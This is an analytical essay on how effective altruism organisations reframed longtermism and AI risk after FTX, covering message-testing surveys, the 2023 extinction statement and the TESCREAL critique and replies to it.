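In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited tests in which Rethink Priorities found that the educated general public responded about equally well to messages about longtermism and about existential risk. Among terms for the risks themselves, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, a fair way ahead of "existential risk". When people rated how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. These results gave some support for choosing the name "global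 catastrophic risks" for publicity reasons, but little reason to avoid mentioning the long term. One reader pointed out that two of the three most popular messages were mainly about danger, and only the third, about "the children of their children", sounded longtermist.

Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of the wording on 7 November 2024, about a year after Barnes listed the new names. It weighted each sample to resemble the adult population and asked for ratings from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal).

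| Respondents | What they rated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 US adults | Eight causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial description, assigned at random | Wording mattered a great deal for factory farming and digital sentience, and very little for pandemics and climate change |
| About 2,100 US adults | Terms from EA and related fields, shown to separate groups as names, as descriptions or as both | Longtermism did poorly in all three groups |
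| About 1,200 UK adults | General ideas and specific causes, each with its name and a description | AI safety 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65, longtermism 4.75 |

The second study is the most relevant here because it distinguishes reactions to the word from reactions to the idea. Most terms became more popular once people read what they meant. Longtermism was still much less popular than the others, so an ugly or unfamiliar name cannot be the whole problem. The description may have contributed, since it presented an abstract moral view about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the descriptions of risk reduction named pandemics and nuclear war, which people already feared.

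In Britain, an estimated 78 per cent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 51 per cent would rate AI safety above global catastrophic risk reduction. British respondents were also least interested in learning more about longtermism. Their rating of longtermism, 4.75, was still slightly favourable, being above the midpoint of the scale, but they rated nearly everything else higher.

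AI moved from the bottom of the earlier list to the top of this one, but that does not establish a trend, because the two surveys asked different questions and ChatGPT came out between them.

Rethink Priorities warned against relying on the results before it had repeated them with more wordings. Its descriptions were only a sentence or two long, and each respondent rated several items, which invites comparisons that someone who sees one term in a headline would not make. People who like a phrase also would not necessarily change careers or donate because of it. The results were not obvious in advance, since traders on prediction markets that the researchers set up got four of six wrong, including whether Britons would prefer effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction.

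So the 2024 studies suggest that the organisations picked a better-liked name. They cannot explain why the organisations picked it.

### Whether to discuss longtermism at all

The later argument has been less about the word's reputation than about how useful it is. *“Longtermist causes” is a tricky classification* (2023) had already described how dangers that once seemed remote had come to look urgent, so people with quite different values were working on the same problems and a person's job was no longer a reliable guide to their philosophy.

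Two years later, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* drew the practical conclusion that people should talk about longtermism less. The post allowed that the idea may still be needed to justify work on improving the far future, as opposed to ensuring that there is one, but argued that even there people would learn more by debating particular actions than the general view. It recommended essay collections on subjects such as space governance in place of more essays on longtermism.

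One commenter replied that longtermist writing had a strong record, arguing that many of the most influential technical researchers had read it and that Open Philanthropy's move into AI safety and biosecurity was hard to explain without it. The post's writer agreed that longtermism had motivated many people, but saw a 10 to 40 per cent chance that it had also driven away useful people who were less philosophical. Another commenter expected longtermism to matter more in a few decades, once governments had taken the cheap opportunities to reduce risk and only the odder priorities remained.

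*Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* (2025) called longtermism boring and "insufficiently practical". So by 2025, some people inside the movement had reasons to avoid the word that were unrelated to FTX.

Other writers were less concerned about the word than about the ideas and habits that disappeared with it. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Matt Reardon, who posts as Mjreard, described a "tidal wave" of people who had once called themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. He opened with an admittedly fictionalised account of a retreat where hardly anyone was vegetarian and a talk on giving away one's income met with polite puzzlement. As better evidence, he reported that he had several times met people who had finished a well-known AI safety course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. This is close to what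 Barnes had predicted, though a few conversations cannot show how common it is.

Reardon accepted that organisations sometimes need a neutral name to build alliances, and thought few of the compromises so far were foolish. But he feared that people who put off talking about their values until they had influence would forget what the influence was for. He had heard people defend the move to AI as more honest, because community builders had long counted careers in AI as their main success. He answered that these community builders had really wanted people to do the most good, and that "AI safety" was only their current guess at how.

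MacAskill (2025) gives some support to the suspicion that concern about publicity shaped what people said. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he wrote that after FTX much of the movement's core had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for EA's brand when it should have asked which ideas were true and important. He found the reaction understandable at first but thought it had lingered, failed even as PR and damaged the movement's thinking. He was describing EA communications in general and did not mention the renamings, so his account makes Barnes's guess more plausible but does not confirm it.

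The former CEA employee hbesceli (2026) argues in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that CEA still treats the loss of trust after FTX too much as a branding problem. But if organisers mainly hope that people will go into fields such as AI safety, hbesceli thinks it is more honest to recruit for those fields directly rather than through EA, much as Zabel suggested in her July 2022 memo.

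## How was AI risk presented afterwards, and did that answer the TESCREAL critique?

In June 2023, CEA's head of communications, Shakeel Hashim, published his team's plans, which set out CEA's thinking about the EA brand. Hostile press coverage had died down by then, though he expected some to return in the autumn with Bankman-Fried's trial and several new books. Polls suggested that FTX had not changed the general public's opinion of EA. Hashim was less sure about people who had heard of both EA and FTX, probably including many journalists and politicians.

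AI safety advocates needed to persuade those same people. Hashim, who had spent most of the previous few weeks on AI, thought regulatory debates were moving so fast that the next six months might be a brief chance to influence policy. His best guess was that the EA brand was "neutral-to-harmful" for this work, so he proposed building a coalition for AI safety without EA branding.

He planned for CEA to present EA itself through its own channels, as a kind of university for research and debate, and not to repeat the press campaign of summer 2022. He also wanted effective giving to grow without the "baggage" of EA. Effective giving mostly means donating to global health charities, so his worry can't have been only about longtermism.

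"Neutral-to-harmful" was an informed guess. Worries in Washington about hosting an EA Global there gave it a little support and were the main reason CEA's events staff preferred Boston for a possible 2024 conference. The staff did not say how many people had objected or whether the EA name had damaged anyone's work.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-known warning about AI in 2023 did not mention EA or longtermism. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

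The statement gives no reason for its claim, whereas a longtermist would cite the future lives that extinction would prevent. It also leaves out how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI would cause it and what governments should do. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though many longtermists would rank it above them. Both a longtermist and someone concerned only about their own children could therefore sign it.

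It does keep the word "extinction", and in that respect it is closer to longtermism than the new names, which Barnes had criticised for being vague about extinction.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was brief for a practical reason. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show that a growing number of experts were worried. A sentence with fewer premises can attract more signatures. The Center published the statement before Hashim published his plan, and neither page credits an EA organisation with the wording, so the statement is poor evidence of a retreat by EA organisations.

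The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned misuse, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate problems. That did not satisfy critics who thought talk of extinction distracted from harms AI companies were already causing.

### How the TESCREAL critique developed

The philosopher Émile Torres promoted longtermism for about a decade before publicly turning against it in December 2019, a change described in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. In 2021 Torres published two essays, in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, which argued that longtermists care so much about humanity's "potential" that they neglect disasters people could recover from, including climate change.

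A long reply on the EA Forum accused Torres of selective quotation. In one example, Torres had quoted Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work on existential risk shaped longtermism, describing a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggested that people should perhaps regard both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters as unimaginably bad. The omission matters, although it is easy to see why the phrase alarmed people.

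Nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Wired published the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She argued that EA was driving AI's research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Her example of a better approach was Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori and licensed the data so that Māori benefit first.

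When Gebru and Torres then wrote a paper together, they kept having to list the same overlapping movements, so Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL. Torres explained it in June 2023 in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Letter | Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| E | Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, now mostly defunct |
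| S | Singularitarianism | Runaway technological progress, perhaps from self-improving AI, will transform the world |
| C | Cosmism, in its modern form | Merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| R | Rationalism | Learn to reason better; a community that grew from the website LessWrong |
| E | Effective altruism | Use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Make improving the long-term future a key moral priority |

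Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They argued that the TESCREAL bundle of ideas drives the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities that match or exceed a person's. They traced the bundle back to the eugenics movement. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they drew on the writings of leading figures, journalism about money and personal connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

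Gebru and Torres link the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics through transhumanism. Early eugenicists tried to change the population by controlling who had children. Some, including Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, also imagined going beyond the human species. Genetic engineering later raised the possibility of "improving" people within one generation, and Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics. As evidence that the old prejudices survived, they point to a preoccupation with IQ and to favourable citations of Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they call racist. Torres also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in the 1990s and has since apologised for.

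Gebru and Torres's evidence that the TESCREAL movements form a single community is mostly about people and money. Bostrom took part in several of the movements, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk. Gebru and Torres say that a group of present and former billionaires, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle.

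Gebru and Torres's argument about AGI does not depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against its intended use, but a system meant to do anything has no defined use to test against. They conclude that nobody can build such a system safely, and that developers should build tools with specific purposes. They also argue that warnings about future extinction help companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harm to workers, users and the environment. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, makes the same charge about the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity".

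The evidence of overlap is good, and Huxley's place in both movements is documented. The causal claim is harder to establish. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want profits, and profit could explain much of the race without any philosophy. Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone linked to more than one part of it. The second definition covers almost every longtermist in EA, since longtermism grew out of EA, and fitting it is not evidence that someone wants to become posthuman.

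### Replies to the critique

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to the TESCREAL critique in 2023 as left-wing futurists. They shared some of its objections to these philosophies and to the billionaires attracted to them, but accused Gebru and Torres of thinking like conspiracy theorists. They argued that each philosophy has a progressive wing, and that condemning the whole bundle discourages people from thinking about emerging technology when they most need to. They were still making this case in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

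The accusation of conspiracy thinking seems unfair. As one EA Forum user replied, the overlaps are obvious, and nearly all of the labels fit Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case about variety, because a person who gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities is practising effective altruism and need not accept any of the other six ideas.

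Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds the acronym useful for one purpose, helping outsiders follow arguments about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate it, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs that everybody in it holds, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

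Brennan also doubts that longtermists act on the alarming thought experiments Torres quotes. Few people, if any, devote their careers to AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance of helping future digital minds. Longtermists generally expect powerful AI well before 2100. Brennan therefore thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

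That is mostly right about how worried people should be, but philosophy still affects how much they should give up to reduce the danger. Another commenter on the EA Forum, who was sceptical about extinction from AI, took this problem more seriously than Brennan did. Building advanced AI might kill everyone, but delaying it might mean humanity never builds it and loses an enormous future population. Someone who gives that population great weight could justify exposing the public to risks it would never accept. The commenter thought Torres and Gebru sometimes made false or misleading claims about EA, but that EAs would do better to work on this problem than to get upset about bad press.

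Scholars hold different views of the TESCREAL bundle. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) treated it as a set of distinct but overlapping communities, and reported the charge that their influence undermines the legitimacy of AI alignment research. Others warned in 2024 that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risked making their target look more uniform than it is. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) found that longtermism can either motivate criticism of AGI on grounds of existential risk or make AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

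*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is closer to Gebru and Torres. It links the promotion of AGI to "longtermist ethics" that justify sacrifices today for a supposedly greater future, and cites Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down will cost lives as an example. But Andreessen is talking about deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which he thinks AI could soon prevent. His argument doesn't depend on any premise about the distant future, so "longtermist" is a poor description of it.

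### Does a case based on present lives escape it?

Nanda's case for working on AI avoids the moral objection because it does not weigh unborn people against the living. Torres's most serious charge against longtermists is that they would regard the loss of trillions of unborn people as a greater tragedy than eight billion deaths, and might harm the living to prevent that loss.

Presenting AI risk without appealing to future people also avoids an argument that had put Gebru off EA long before. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled someone telling her more than ten years earlier that even a minuscule chance of an AI wiping out humanity should take priority, because so many people would live in the future. If those future people aren't counted, the chance has to be larger to justify that priority.

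Leaving future people out of the argument can change its conclusion as well as its wording. Suppose, using invented figures, that advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of all deaths, and that waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Waiting would save an expected 8 million people now alive but allow 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, so somebody who counts only the living should want to go faster. A longtermist who also counts 100 trillion future people would expect waiting to save another 100 billion lives, and should want to wait.

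Changing the argument does not answer the rest of the critique. An organisation that does so still has the same founders, funders and history, and critics who already suspect its motives may see the new argument as a disguise. Gebru and Torres's objection to building a system that nobody can test does not depend on why anyone wants to build it. The charge about accountability applies just as well to the 2023 statement, which never mentioned future generations but was signed by three people running companies that were trying to build AGI. The origins of a movement's ideas do not show whether AI is dangerous, which is a reason to reject part of the critique, but that reason holds whatever name the movement uses.

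Open Philanthropy, Giving What We Can and CEA did not mention TESCREAL in the reasons they published for a new name. Zabel wrote her memo in July 2022, before the acronym was in public use. Torres's 2021 essays came early enough to have had some influence, and an organisation might prefer not to mention criticism that had affected it, but there is no direct evidence that the critique caused any of the changes.

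### AGI, jobs and children

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go safely, because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It kept its existing advice on other problems online. CEA's chief of staff respected the decision but expected it to leave gaps in support for the EA community that CEA might have to fill. Most of Open Philanthropy's 2023 working group had wanted 80,000 Hours to be more open about its focus, and it was now open about its focus on AI.

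The change also put more emphasis on "AGI", the term Gebru and Torres most distrust. They see it as part of the ideology they are criticising, and they think that planning for AGI's arrival concedes that somebody should build it. 80,000 Hours would presumably answer that companies are building it anyway.

Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" that October, mainly to correct a misconception that was nearly the opposite of the TESCREAL charge. Some people had concluded from its grants for reducing risk that it opposed AI, or technological progress in general. It replied that it was strongly pro-technology and a major funder of scientific research. Two lesser reasons were that the new name was shorter and described what the programme was for, rather than what it was against as the old name had.

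Open Philanthropy also said that some of the best opportunities might lie in achieving AI's greatest possible benefits. It acknowledged that it could have described this as reducing the risk of "missing the highest-upside outcomes". That is very close to Barnes's point about a world that survives but wastes its potential, so the programme had given a characteristically longtermist concern a clearer place without using the word "longtermism". This interest in AI's benefits also gives Gebru and Torres more to object to, since they see promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse as parts of the same outlook.

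Open Philanthropy's emphasis varied with its audience. The announcement on its website reported that many experts thought AI could endanger civilisation. A version for LessWrong, where many readers worry about AI taking over, was consistent with this but blunter. It added that Open Philanthropy's view of that danger had not changed and that it found human extinction by this route "scarily plausible".

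By then some campaigners had begun to doubt whether they should lead with extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four messages chosen at random and asked which was the most and which the least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

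Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method shows which messages people prefer over others, so a low score does not mean that warnings of extinction have no effect. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might write, and one badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers asked people what would make them act but did not check whether they acted. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

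The result is compatible with Rethink Priorities' finding that the British public liked the idea of AI safety, because people can approve of preventing a disaster and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children. Search data also support the result. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement but stayed low overall, and news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot attracted far more interest in 2025.

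Trippenbach and colleagues still worry about extinction, and say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act. They hope that public anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophes, but they admit that it might lead only to parental controls. Their advice would bring campaigns closer to the harms Gebru wants addressed, but partly to protect against a danger she considers hypothetical. It also raises Barnes's worry about candour again, because a parent who signs a petition about chatbots may not know that its organisers are also trying to prevent human extinction.
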